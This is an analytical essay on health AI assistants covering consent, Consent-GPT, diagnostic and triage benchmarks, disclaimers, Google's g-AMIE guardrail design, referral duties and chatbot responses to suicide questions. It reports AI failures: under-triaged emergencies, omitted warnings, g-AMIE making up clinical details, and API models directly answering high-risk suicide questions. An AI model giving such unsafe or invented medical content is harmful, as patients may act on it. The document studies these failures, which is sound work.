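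Checking two of the three triggers requires only a clock and a log. The third requires a fact extractor, and Utah's wording makes extraction harder by including users who "otherwise" prompt the question. "Are you real?" should count. "Do you have children?" probably should too, if the user seems to expect an answer about a real person's life, but an extractor could easily miss it.

### Consent to care through the assistant

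*Ethical Decision-Making Guidelines for Mental Health Clinicians* (Pillay, 2025) combines the codes of four US professional associations with published AI principles. Under its guidelines, a clinician who uses AI in treatment should tell the client what the AI can and cannot do, how it may affect diagnosis and cost, and what happens to the client's data. The handling of data requires separate consent. If the client refuses the use of AI, the clinician should offer a human alternative where feasible.

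The statutes require much less. According to Manatt Health's *Health AI Policy Tracker* (2026), new laws in Maine, Rhode Island and Colorado require therapists to obtain consent for some uses of AI, mainly when a session is recorded or transcribed. By contrast, a man who asks a general chatbot whether to stop his antidepressant has agreed only to the terms of service.

Asking a question is a fair sign of wanting the answer, so an assistant can give plain information without asking for explicit consent. It should get explicit consent before changing someone's treatment. Manatt Health reports that in June 2026 the company UpDoc announced FDA clearance for a product that talks with patients between appointments and adjusts their doses within limits set by their clinician. Before agreeing to this, a patient should know what the limits are and whom to call if a new dose makes her feel worse.

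Valid consent has five elements: capacity, information, understanding, voluntariness and the right to withdraw. A chat window suits some of these much better than others.

**Capacity** is the ability to understand the relevant information, retain it, weigh it and communicate a decision. Doctors presume that adults have it and watch for signs that they don't, such as drowsiness or confusion. A text assistant can look for such signs only in what the user writes. It could detect that a user has asked the same question four times, but a garbled message may come from delirium or from a cracked phone screen. When a user's capacity is in doubt, it is sensible for the assistant to bring in a person.

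An assistant is most useful for giving **information**, because it can answer questions for as long as the patient likes. But its answers are often hard to read. *Enhancing Patients’ Informed Consent Through AI* (Dababneh, Hébert and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 33 studies and found that chatbots' answers were usually harder to read than the recommended US eighth-grade level (age about 13). In one of these studies, ChatGPT's answers fell from a twelfth-grade level to between seventh and eighth grade when the researchers asked it to simplify them. Simplifying can also make the explanation of risks worse. *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making* describes a Korean study of liver surgery in which a model made the text easier to read, but reviewers then rated the descriptions of risk lower.

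A click on "I understand" is poor evidence that a patient understands. An assistant can get better evidence by asking her to explain the plan in her own words, then go back over whatever she leaves out, which few clinicians have time to do with every patient.

**Voluntariness** is the hardest element to check, because a relative may be standing nearby or typing the answers. The operator can also pressure the patient unintentionally. If the alternative to the assistant is a three-month wait for a human appointment, we can infer little about what the patient wants from her agreement to use it.

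A user can **withdraw** by closing the window, but if the assistant is managing her doses, she may then stay on the last dose with nobody monitoring her. Someone who can take over her care has to learn that she has withdrawn.

### Minors, people in crisis and people with cognitive impairment

Children usually need a parent's consent for treatment. But in England a child under 16 can consent if she is mature enough to understand what is involved, and some US states let teenagers consent to counselling. An assistant cannot apply these rules without knowing the user's age. Most companion-bot laws impose their extra duties only if the provider knows, or has reason to know, that the user is a minor, which gives providers some incentive not to find out. Tobey and colleagues note that Colorado and Georgia address this by requiring providers to estimate users' ages, though Georgia requires this only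 in proportion to the risk of sexually explicit content.

New York went further in October 2026. *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* (LaCasse) reports that developers may not design chatbots that present themselves to children as human. Providers must check users' ages, offer a method that does not rely on government identification, and delete the age data afterwards. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027. With narrow exceptions, Connecticut forbids companies from offering minors a companion bot that could foreseeably provide mental health services.

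Requiring parental consent makes sense for a course of therapy but less sense for a single question. A girl who wants to ask about contraception or violence at home may not be able to tell her parents that she is asking, so an assistant that requires their consent would refuse the children who most need help.

In a crisis, consent should not delay help. Doctors may treat an unconscious patient without it, and an assistant needs no permission to give someone the number of a crisis line. But if a user agrees to a longer-lasting commitment while she is suicidal, such as a subscription, a research study or a treatment programme, the operator should ask for her consent again when she is calmer.

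The studies provide very little information about people with cognitive impairment. Donner and colleagues excluded anyone whose impairment would hinder consent, which was proper but leaves open how disclosure and consent should work for them. The law partly addresses this by letting a representative act for the patient. A Texas provider can give the AI notice to the patient's personal representative, and in Maine and Rhode Island a legal representative can consent to the use of AI in therapy. But a representative's signature does not help the patient recognize the AI when it telephones. A patient with cognitive impairment may understand one day that the caller is a machine and forget by the next morning, so these patients should get the notice at the start of every conversation.

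### The Consent-GPT argument

Before an operation, a surgeon normally discusses the options with the patient, who decides in principle to go ahead. Someone then has to explain the procedure in detail and get the consent form signed, which British hospitals often delegate to a junior doctor. Allen, Earp and colleagues (2023) ask in *Consent-GPT* whether hospitals could delegate this task to a language model.

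In the proposal's example, a patient named Jane has chosen with her doctor to have her fallopian tubes tied. In the weeks before surgery, she asks an app questions at home. The app sends the transcript to her and her doctor, who briefly confirms the information and her decision on the day of surgery. The proposal covers only competent adults, and the app would refer to the doctor any concern it could not resolve.

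The argument rests on failures in the present system. In a survey of 281 trainees in obstetrics and gynaecology, nearly 90% had obtained consent for a procedure without knowing enough about its risks. Among Irish surgical interns, 57% had never had a senior colleague formally explain the procedure, and 73% had never been supervised while taking consent. Patients often sign on the morning of the operation. An app would give Jane weeks instead of minutes to decide, standardise what patients hear, and leave a complete record. In a study of Gia, a chatbot that obtained consent for genomic research, referral to consent took 11 fewer days than with staff.

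One objection that Allen and colleagues consider is that the model may give false information. They reply that hospitals should test it formally before use, that junior doctors make mistakes too, and that a transcript lets somebody check. Their own demonstration supports the last point. Jane complains that the app never told her about pain or changes to her periods. The transcript shows that she is right about the pain, but that the app had told her that her periods would not change. The opening explanation also leaves out ectopic pregnancy, a recognised danger if the operation fails. This is a serious gap, because failure to mention a complication is the most common reason for complaints about consent.

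They treat privacy as a problem hospitals already have with electronic records. They also propose simpler replies and attention checks, since patients might click through without reading. They admit that the evidence on trust is thin.

Responsibility is a harder issue. The UK's General Medical Council says that a delegate must feel competent for the task and agree to seek help when necessary. The paper concedes that a model cannot assess its own abilities or bear responsibility as a doctor can. It leaves final responsibility with the treating doctor and suggests that developers share some liability. It also acknowledges that nobody knows whether surgeons would spend more time reading the transcripts than they save. Some places may not allow this delegation at all. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held in 2017 that a surgeon could not rely on his assistant to inform the patient, and a court that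 rejects a trained human delegate is very unlikely to accept an app.

Allen and colleagues conclude that a model would probably do better than junior doctors, and that hospitals might have a duty to use one if the evidence confirms this. This is a low bar, since a hospital could also improve without AI by training its juniors properly or holding the conversation a week earlier. Still, the failings Allen and colleagues cite are common, and an app might be easier to introduce than extra staff time.

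The case is weaker on voluntariness. When Jane says that she is unsure about the operation but doesn't want to upset her partner, the app tells her that the decision should be primarily about her and suggests discussing it thoroughly with her partner. This advice is reasonable for many couples but bad if the partner is coercing her. A good clinician would try to see her alone. The paper notes that junior doctors don't formally assess voluntariness either, but they at least see the patient in person.

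### What the trials found

Dababneh and colleagues describe three randomised trials with results for AI-assisted consent. In a Turkish trial, patients who used GPT-3 to ask about coronary angiography, an X-ray examination of the heart's arteries, understood its risks significantly better than those who went through the usual consent process with a doctor. The two groups were about equally satisfied. This trial is the most direct support for the Consent-GPT argument.

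In a Canadian trial, men talked to ChatGPT before a consultation about vasectomy. Clinicians rated their understanding at 8.8, compared with 6.7 for the control group, but the patients' understanding was not scored by a test. The consultations were also about three minutes shorter. In a Chinese trial on knee replacement, patients with ChatGPT-assisted consent were less anxious and more satisfied with the information. Both results are welcome, but patients can also be less anxious because they have misunderstood the risks.

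The reviewers had some concerns about bias in all three trials, partly because patients always know whether they have used a chatbot. They also warn that these tools may help confident, well-educated users most, whereas the patients who struggle with consent forms tend to be older, poorer or less fluent in the language. They recommend that a clinician still supervise the final conversation.

The Berlin study shows why. The doctor typed each patient's questions into ChatGPT and read the answers aloud. With the standard version, 15 of 39 answers contained false or misleading material. When the researchers gave the model the hospital's own document about the operation, the number fell to 5 of 52. The groups were small and not randomised. The model dates from May 2024, so current error rates are probably lower. But in Berlin a doctor was there to correct each error before the patient left, whereas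 Jane would have gone home and believed the error until her surgeon read the transcript, perhaps weeks later.

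## How accurate must it be, and what advice may it give?

A health assistant's reply is accurate enough if a user who relies on it is likely to do the right thing. The reply must be true, and it must also include any warning whose absence could hurt the user. The assistant must ask for the facts it needs before it draws a conclusion, and say how certain the conclusion is. The reply must also be clear enough to act on, and a user will find it hard to act on one that only tells her to "seek appropriate care".

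Suppose a 61-year-old woman writes that she gets heartburn whenever she climbs the stairs at work, and asks what she can take for it. The assistant replies that heartburn is common and usually harmless, that antacids often help within minutes, that many people do better with smaller meals and less coffee, and that she should see a doctor if it goes on for more than three weeks. All of this is true, but discomfort that comes on with exertion may be angina, a sign that the heart muscle is not getting enough blood, which people can mistake for heartburn. The assistant treats her guess as a diagnosis. It doesn't mention the heart or ask whether the feeling goes away when she rests. The three-week limit is the easiest advice to act on, and it encourages her to wait.

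An ethical layer that compared each sentence with a medical textbook would let this reply through. To catch it, a rule has to start from the user's message: *if the user reports discomfort in the chest or upper abdomen that comes on with exertion, the reply must mention the heart and advise prompt medical assessment.* Clinicians would have to write such a rule for each of the many dangerous combinations of symptoms. A much shorter, general rule could require the assistant to ask a question before it names a cause, but a pointless question would satisfy it.

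### How accurate current systems are

On some diagnostic tests, AI systems now do much better than general physicians. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) presents a study, published in *Science* in October, of MAI-DxO, a system that runs several AI agents as if they were a panel of doctors. The system or physician had to ask for further findings and order tests, so the study also measured whether they asked the right questions. On the hardest cases, which came from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, MAI-DxO found the correct diagnosis 83% of the time, compared with 36% for generalist physicians who could consult reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

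No specialists took part, although they would normally handle the hardest of these cases, according to IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026). The same report attributes much of the improvement to better underlying models, with OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 doing best. So an ordinary chatbot built on those models probably has much of the same ability. The cases were simulations and did not establish whether patients would fare better, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026).

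Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) describes an earlier study in *Science*, in which researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center tested OpenAI's 2024 model o1 on records of real emergency patients. The model matched and often outperformed doctors at three moments between a patient's arrival and admission. epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026) advises doctors to treat such models as a second opinion until researchers have tested them during actual patient care.

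Tests of advice give less favourable results. *Millions Ask Chatbots About Their Health. Too Many Answers Could Hurt Them* (Klaus and MacCarthy, 2026) describes a study named NOHARM, in which 29 physicians set the standard for 100 clinical cases. The share of advice that could cause severe harm ranged from 8.9% for GPT-5.5 to 24.5% for Llama 4 Maverick. The lower figure means little without the rate for doctors on the same cases, though Klaus and MacCarthy treat even that figure as alarming. In the first version of the study, from December 2025, the best models did better on safety than generalist physicians. About three-quarters of the errors in that version were omissions, as in the heartburn reply. *How accurate are AI chatbots when we ask them a medical question?* (Houston, 2026) reports that a fifth of the answers from five consumer chatbots were "highly problematic".

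Interviewing is still a weakness of language models, at least in psychiatry, so a model that reasons well when given a complete case may still fail to get all the details from a patient. *MentalHospital* (2026) compares 12 language models with 8 experts and 14 trainees in simulated psychiatric consultations. On the objective measures of clinical competence, the experts scored an average of 37 percentage points higher than the strongest medical model. Raters gave the best models higher marks than the experts for the appropriateness of treatment (3.48 against 2.96) but lower marks for professional interviewing (3.72 against 4.25).

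### What happens when members of the public use them

Most of these tests leave out the user. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) describes a study by Andrew Bean, Adam Mahdi and colleagues that included users. Doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a young man with a severe headache after a night out and a new mother who is constantly breathless and exhausted. Nearly 1,300 adults in the UK had to say what might be wrong and what to do next, such as seeing a GP or going to hospital. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or any other method they liked, usually a search engine.

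When researchers gave medical scenarios directly to the models, they identified the condition 95% of the time and recommended the right action 56% of the time. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* reports that people using the same models identified the condition less than 35% of the time and chose the right action about 44% of the time. People using search engines did slightly better at identifying the condition, succeeding more than 40% of the time. Scimex's *Medical decision-making not improved by AI chatbots* reports that chatbot users were no better than the control group at choosing the right action.

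Accuracy in identifying the condition was some 60 points lower when participants used the models than when the models worked alone, mostly because of poor communication. Participants often didn't know which details mattered, and gave them a few at a time. The models mixed good and bad suggestions, and participants sometimes ignored a correct diagnosis. Accuracy in choosing what to do was only about 12 points lower, partly because the models alone were wrong so often.

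Two participants described the same brain bleed to GPT-4o, both mentioning a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One wrote that she had "suddenly developed the worst headache ever", and the model told her to get immediate help. The other called it a "terrible headache", and the model suggested it was a migraine and recommended rest in a dark room. Following that advice could have been fatal. A doctor who heard "terrible headache" would have asked how quickly it came on.

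These were among the best models of late 2024. The gap has probably narrowed since then, but it is unclear by how much, because nobody seems to have published a repeat of the experiment with current models. *The weakest link in AI health advice is the patient–AI model conversation* (Flashman, 2026) still relies on the Oxford study as evidence for the claim in its title. The Microsoft results suggest that systems have become much better at asking questions. But the simulated patient in that study supplied a finding whenever the system asked for it, and a frightened person may misunderstand the question or leave out something embarrassing. On the other hand, the Oxford participants had only read about the symptoms they described, whereas someone with a real headache knows how quickly it came on, if the assistant asks.

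### Do disclaimers discharge the duty?

A company could argue that it meets its duty by warning users that the assistant is not a doctor and may be wrong, because an adult who relies on the answer after that warning has accepted the risk.

Many models no longer give a medical disclaimer. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) put 500 commonly searched medical questions to each model three times. They counted a disclaimer only if the reply said that the model was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice. The share of replies with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for the 2022 model to 0.97% for the 2025 models. GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 gave none.

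The starting figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the decline was uneven. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash still gave a disclaimer in 57.2% of its replies in 2024. Sharma and colleagues also did not count "I suggest you consult your physician" as a disclaimer, though it is arguably more useful than a statement about what the model is. The old disclaimers were also badly placed. GPT-3.5 Turbo attached one to 80.7% of its answers on mental health but only 0.3% of those on medication safety and drug interactions, where a wrong answer can be fatal. For medical images, the more accurate models gave fewer disclaimers.

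Sharma and colleagues want developers to require disclaimers in every medical reply. This would help only if users heeded them, and the evidence that they do is poor. In *But it sounded confident*, participants judged chatbot advice of varying accuracy, with and without disclaimers. The disclaimers had mixed effects on whether people wanted a second opinion. Participants also tended to find the chatbot confident even when its wording was tentative, so hedged language may not convey uncertainty either. However, they often recognised inaccurate advice and trusted it less.

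Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, surveyed 52 people and found that the position of a disclaimer made no significant difference to how much they said it influenced them. Some took the disclaimer as a sign of honesty and trusted the text more. This evidence is weak because the sample was small and the ratings may not measure influence at all. People who saw no disclaimer rated its influence at 3.12 out of 5, almost the same as those who saw one in a banner at the top (3.26).

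Better evidence comes from what patients did. *Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment at a large public hospital in Sichuan, China, in June 2025. The researchers offered a chatbot to a random half of the patients who booked online with participating physicians, for use before the visit. The screen reminded users throughout that the chatbot did not replace professional advice. Only 17% of those offered the chatbot used it, but the offer reduced the chance of receiving a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from 87%, and increased the chance of a diagnostic test by 2.7 points, from 23%. These changes matched the advice in the chat logs. The researchers did not vary the reminder, so the effect might have been larger without it, but the reminder clearly did not stop the advice from affecting care.

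People who consult a chatbot on their own also follow its advice. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment by Luettgau and colleagues in which people reported following an AI's advice on health, careers and relationships after 20-minute conversations.

A company that knows its users will act on a reply cannot make a dangerous reply acceptable by telling them not to act on it, though a disclaimer is easy to add and may still matter in court. An ethical layer should therefore never treat a disclaimer as a defeater. A reply that breaks a rule on accuracy should still count as breaking it when "this is not medical advice" follows.

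### General information and individual advice

Another way to limit the damage from errors is to let an assistant explain medicine in general but not give individualised medical advice. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) defines such advice as either a diagnosis based on an interpretation of the patient's symptoms, history or test results, or a recommendation tailored to her needs, which may concern treatment, medication, lifestyle, tests or referral.

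A rough way to tell advice from general information is to check whether the reply would change if somebody else asked the question. "Ibuprofen can harm people with kidney disease" is true for everyone, while "With your kidneys, you should avoid ibuprofen" is advice. But if a user has just mentioned her kidney disease and asked about ibuprofen, the general sentence amounts to the same advice. The boundary depends on the conversation as well as the reply, so a fact extractor that reads only the reply will often misclassify it.

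People disagree about it too. Vedadi and colleagues had three raters label each of the 1,309 turns in 100 earlier dialogues, and agreement was 80%. In one of their later test conversations, a patient asked what a "complete mole" on her pathology report meant. A nurse practitioner explained that this kind of pregnancy is never viable and can be associated with cancer, and said that her hormone level should be monitored. The rater did not count this as definite advice, although the statement about monitoring comes close.

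Commercial models observe the boundary more often for drugs than for tests. The chatbot in the Sichuan experiment added a caution 87.6% of the time when it mentioned an antibiotic, and 69.7% of the time when it mentioned any other medicine except a traditional Chinese remedy. When it mentioned diagnostic tests, it recommended them without any caution 94.5% of the time. Suggesting a test for a particular patient is advice under Vedadi and colleagues' definition, just as suggesting a drug is. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to liability, since a developer may have to pay for harm from a recommended drug but never pays for an unnecessary scan. Their data cannot prove this motive, because caution about drugs also protects patients who might take them unsupervised.

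Whatever the motive, the chatbot influenced care by being cautious about only one kind of advice. It also raised these subjects itself, mentioning general medication in 58.9% of its replies, while patients mentioned it in 11.4% of their messages. An ethical layer with a rule about medication would restrict advice on doses but not on tests, which could have a similar effect. Each reply may look reasonable by itself, so operators should check for this effect by comparing what users do next.

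### Guardrailed AMIE

Vedadi and colleagues applied their definition in guardrailed AMIE, or g-AMIE, a version of a diagnostic chatbot from Google. It interviews the patient but leaves all individual advice to a physician, who can review the case later. A consultation works as follows:

1. A dialogue agent takes the history, including the main complaint, past illnesses, medicines and family history. Before each message it updates a summary of what it knows and decides whether it can draw up a list of possible diagnoses.
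2. It then asks questions that help to distinguish between these diagnoses, without telling the patient what they are.
3. It reads its summary back, asks the patient to correct it, invites questions, and explains that a physician will receive the transcript.
4. During all of this, a separate guardrail agent checks each draft before the patient sees it. If the draft contains individual advice, the agent revises it, with at most three attempts per turn.
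5. After the conversation, another agent writes a medical note with four parts: what the patient reported, measurable findings, the likely diagnoses, and a plan. It also drafts a message to the patient.
6. The physician reads the note beside the transcript and edits both the note and the message. She then either signs off the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

The guardrail agent is a model judge that works from a written definition with examples. When a patient asked whether her problem could be something serious like cancer, g-AMIE acknowledged her worry and said it could not discuss specific possibilities at that time.

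Patient actors played 60 scenarios three times each, once with g-AMIE and once with each of two groups of clinicians working under the same restrictions. One group was 20 early-career primary care physicians, and the other was 10 nurse practitioners and 10 physician assistants. More experienced physicians reviewed the cases without knowing which of the three had done the interview, and independent physicians rated the results.

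| | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultations without individual advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Correct diagnosis ranked first | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Message accepted, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Overall quality after review rated favourably | 68.3% | 43.3% | 35.0% |

g-AMIE also covered 64% of the warning symptoms that examiners had listed for each scenario, more than either group of clinicians. Reviewing one of its cases took about 40% less of a physician's time than a full consultation by text had taken in an earlier study.

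The comparison somewhat favours g-AMIE because physicians normally give a diagnosis during a consultation, and those in the study had not been trained to withhold it or to consult by text. A single rater judged whether each conversation contained advice, which is a weakness because raters often disagreed during development.

The more troubling result is that independent raters found no significant improvement after physicians edited the notes, even though those physicians thought about 40% of the sections needed clinically relevant edits. In 21.7% of g-AMIE's scenarios, the quality of the diagnosis went down after the edits. The raters approved of the reviewing physician's final decision in only half of g-AMIE's cases. Vedadi and colleagues suspect that the raters and reviewers wanted different things from a note, which may explain part of this. The reviewers did consistently correct details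 that g-AMIE had made up. This study doesn't show that physician sign-off improves the advice, though sign-off does make a licensed person answerable for it.

Other services involve a clinician more closely in the conversation. With Mo, a chatbot from the telehealth company Alan, a general practitioner must rate every reply within 15 minutes and can take over the conversation. This catches mistakes sooner but requires a doctor to be available for every conversation.

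### People who have no clinician

The case for withholding individual advice is strongest when a physician will soon provide it. A g-AMIE patient who is told "I can't provide a diagnosis" will get one from a doctor after the review, but a person without a doctor who gets the same reply from a general chatbot is left without a diagnosis.

Clinicians recognised this problem before ChatGPT existed. *Health Professionals' Views on the Use of Conversational Agents for Health Care* (MacNeill, MacNeill and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews from 2021 with 24 Canadian physicians, nurses and mental health professionals. The interviewees hoped that chatbots would help people at any hour and in rural areas with few specialists. They also wanted to restrict chatbots to routine tasks and to give health professionals some oversight of their development and use. These wishes conflict if oversight means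 that a clinician must oversee every case, because the places with the least care have the fewest clinicians to do so.

Diagnostic results like Microsoft's make withholding advice look harmful, but they come from systems given well-prepared cases, whereas people seeking advice would be using a chatbot alone. Chatbots should be compared with what these people would do otherwise, such as search the web, ask a relative or wait. In the Oxford study, chatbots did not improve on those alternatives. The argument for giving more advice therefore depends on newer models doing better with ordinary users, which is plausible but needs to be tested in a trial.

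The Sichuan experiment is somewhat reassuring. Patients there book directly with specialists, without a family doctor to guide them, and consultations at the hospital last about nine minutes. Chen and colleagues found no sign of worse short-term outcomes among patients who had access to the chatbot. Physicians reported that patients who had used it described their symptoms more clearly, though they also thought these patients were less likely to follow medical advice. But all of the patients then saw a doctor, who could correct any mistake the chatbot had made.

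A sensible standard of accuracy would depend on what the assistant replaces. If it does a clinician's job, it should be at least as accurate as that clinician. If the user has nobody to ask, it should leave her better off than a web search would, and operators should test this with real users. The limit on advice should also depend on how much harm a mistake could do and whether the user could reverse it. Changing a dose should require a physician's approval, but telling a user what her symptoms might mean, and how uncertain this is, usually should not.

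A blanket ban on individual advice would also block some of the most important replies. Vedadi and colleagues' definition of such advice includes tests and referrals, so a general chatbot that strictly enforced the ban could not tell the woman on the stairs to have her heart checked today. In g-AMIE, a physician would read her case and could tell her. If no physician reads the cases, the ban needs an exception for advice to seek care.

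## When must it refer the user to a human or to emergency care?

"Seek medical help" can mean four things. An assistant can advise the user to make an appointment, send her to emergency care, give her the number of a crisis line, or hand the conversation over to a person. A woman who gets heartburn when she climbs stairs should see a doctor that day. If the discomfort starts while she is sitting still and doesn't go away, she needs an ambulance, and she could die if the assistant only advises her to see a doctor that day.

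Each duty therefore needs its own trigger, its own deadline and its own test of whether the assistant has done it. A workable set would be:

| Duty | Trigger | Deadline | When the assistant has done it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advise an appointment | A symptom that a clinician should assess but that poses no immediate danger | Before the conversation ends | The reply says whom to see, how soon, and which changes would make it an emergency |
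| Send to emergency care | Signs of a possible threat to life, or of lasting injury within hours | The start of the next reply | The reply tells the user to call or go now, and gives the right number for her location |
| Give a crisis line | Any sign that the user may harm herself, including an indirect one | The next reply | The user has a number or text service that works where she is and at that hour |
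| Hand over to a person | The user asks for a person, or is in danger and cannot or will not make the call herself | Minutes | A person has made contact with the user and can read the conversation |

Two duties to refer can arise at once, so the rules also need an order of priority. Someone who has taken an overdose, for example, needs an ambulance first and a crisis line afterwards.

If a referral rule sets no deadline, a late referral counts as a success. In *A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots*, only three of seven chatbots gave a suicidal user a specific number to call. Two of the three, Claude and a Character.AI bot, gave it two messages after the user had indicated suicidal thoughts. A check that searched the whole conversation for a phone number would have passed both.

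### Listing a number and handing over

If the assistant only lists a phone number, the user has to decide to call, find somewhere private, perhaps wait in a queue, and then tell her story again. In a live handover, the service contacts her, and the person who takes over already knows what she wrote. A program can detect a phone number in the text of a reply, but to confirm a handover it needs a record that someone reached the user.

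*Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* (Glasner, Michero and Stewart, 2026) describes how Sona, a mental-health chatbot, referred users to clinicians. It covers two groups of US adults in April and July 2026. The app gave everyone a standard questionnaire that includes a question about suicidal thoughts. In July, a language model also read each transcript for signs of danger. An alert put crisis numbers on the user's screen and notified a team of clinicians, and the first one available phoned the user.

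The clinicians started trying to contact people after about 11 minutes on average, but they reached only 25 of 81 in April and 73 of 172 in July, when they also sent text messages. In April they emailed a list of resources to the 56 people who hadn't answered the phone, and two replied. So even in a service built around live handover, most users got only a list. The team documented its attempts for all 365 alerts, and an operator that counted only attempts would have reported full compliance.

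Detection seems to have been the easier part. On an outside set of test conversations, the model that read transcripts flagged all 58 with active suicidal thoughts and only 2 of 309 without any. But the 309 contained no warning signs at all, so the test left out ambiguous cases. The model read each transcript only after the conversation had ended, which would be too late for someone who became suicidal early in a long conversation. The clinicians worked on weekdays, but 8 of the 50 alerts from conversations arrived on a weekend.

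### Physical emergencies

The best-known test of emergency referral appeared in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026, about six weeks after OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) wrote 30 scenarios, each in one version with only symptoms and history and another that added findings such as blood tests. They varied the patient's race and sex, whether friends or family played down the symptoms, and whether barriers such as a lack of insurance stood in the way of care. In each of the 960 resulting responses, ChatGPT Health had to choose between staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, and going to the emergency department now. Three physicians had set the correct answers.

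ChatGPT Health recommended less urgent care than the patient needed (under-triage) in 33 of 64 responses to clear emergencies (52%), each time advising a visit within 24 to 48 hours. It recommended more urgent care than needed (over-triage) in 83 of 128 responses to clearly non-urgent cases (65%), mostly by suggesting an appointment for something the patient could have managed at home. It never recommended emergency care for these non-urgent patients. In borderline cases, reassurance from friends or family raised the share of changed recommendations from 3.3% to 13.3%.

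ChatGPT Health under-triaged 33 of 64 emergency responses, which many news reports described as missing half of all emergencies. Those responses covered only two conditions, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood), and asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a supplementary test with stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta, it under-triaged none of 128 responses. Its weakness was with emergencies that look moderate at first but may get worse. In the asthma case, it identified the patient's rising carbon dioxide as an early sign of poor ventilation, but treated his ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring.

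OpenAI's disclaimer about diagnosis and treatment, which Healthcare Brew (2026) repeated in its coverage of the study, doesn't answer the criticism, because the feature was meant to do triage. Ramaswamy and colleagues quote OpenAI's launch announcement as saying that the feature would "recommend how urgently to encourage follow-ups with a clinician".

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave a better reply in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. They objected that the test forbade clarifying questions and required a single-letter answer. Working in Australia, where ChatGPT Health was unavailable, they instead gave the 60 vignettes to GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On the four emergency vignettes, the models under-triaged 17% of the time in the original format. The rate was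 50% when the researchers rewrote the cases in a patient's words and let the models answer freely, and 21% when the models had to answer the same rewritten messages with one letter.

Every answer in that 50% told the patient to see a doctor within a day or two, and most added conditions for going to the emergency department. When the ketoacidosis case had no test results, the typical advice was to check glucose and ketones immediately, see a doctor that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient could not check them. The graders had to give this advice a single letter and chose the one for "24 to 48 hours". A patient who followed the advice would probably have been safe.

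The asthma results are harder to explain by the format. When given only the symptoms, the models chose the emergency department in at most 4 of 12 answers in each of the four formats. But the clinician who audited the retest did not agree that this patient had to go there immediately. A rule-writer might want to require emergency care whenever repeated doses of a rescue inhaler bring no relief, since reassuring details would not change what a fixed rule requires. Clinicians would first need to settle whether such patients must go immediately, and they evidently disagree.

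Conditional advice is harder to check than a single instruction. "Go to the emergency department if your ketones are high" works only if the user can measure her ketones. A layer could require every such condition to come with a default, as the ketoacidosis answers did, that tells a user who cannot check the condition to go in anyway.

Newer models have done better in at least one other test, though the cases differ too much for a direct comparison. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (2026) reports that, on questions about breathing problems, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged in 4 of 50 high-risk responses, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 8 and Grok 4.1 in 11. Over-triage was between 5% and 7% across all cases.

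Scripted tools also miss emergencies. In *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage*, ChatGPT and Gemini recognised all five emergencies, while the NHS 111 online checker sent four to the emergency department and recommended a call with a nurse for the fifth, an acute form of glaucoma. One case is too few to judge accuracy, but the nurse could have corrected the mistake, a safeguard that general chatbots lack.

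### Mental-health crises

About 1.2 million people discuss suicidal thoughts with ChatGPT in a single week, according to Speaking of Suicide's *Chatbots and Suicide* (2025). In a survey of people seeking psychotherapy at a German university hospital, reported in *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*, 121 of 197 had used a chatbot in what they considered a personal crisis, and 82 of those 121 had found it unhelpful.

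Models generally handle the extremes of risk well and the middle badly. HealthDay describes a 2025 study in which Ryan McBain and colleagues put 30 questions about suicide to three chatbots, 100 times each. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* identifies the models as GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Clinicians had sorted the questions into five levels by how dangerous a direct answer would be. No chatbot directly answered a question at the highest level, and ChatGPT and Claude always answered those at the lowest. Between the extremes, the chatbots did not meaningfully distinguish the levels of risk. A rule is most useful for these middle questions, because a student, a worried parent or someone in danger may ask them in the same words. A reply that suits all three would usually give the harmless part of the information along with a crisis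 line.

The same group repeated the test in March 2026 with GPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.1 Fast, Llama 4 Scout and Gemini 3 Flash. *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps* (Cantor, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared the companies' own apps with the programming interface (API) that other developers build on. The apps directly answered 4.6% of questions at the highest risk level, and the API answered 24.8%. At the next level down, the apps directly answered 48.4% and the API 80.1%. Of the apps' direct answers at these two levels, 73.9% included a referral. A company that builds a health assistant on one of these models gets the API's behaviour, so it has to add its own crisis rules even if the model's public app looks safe.

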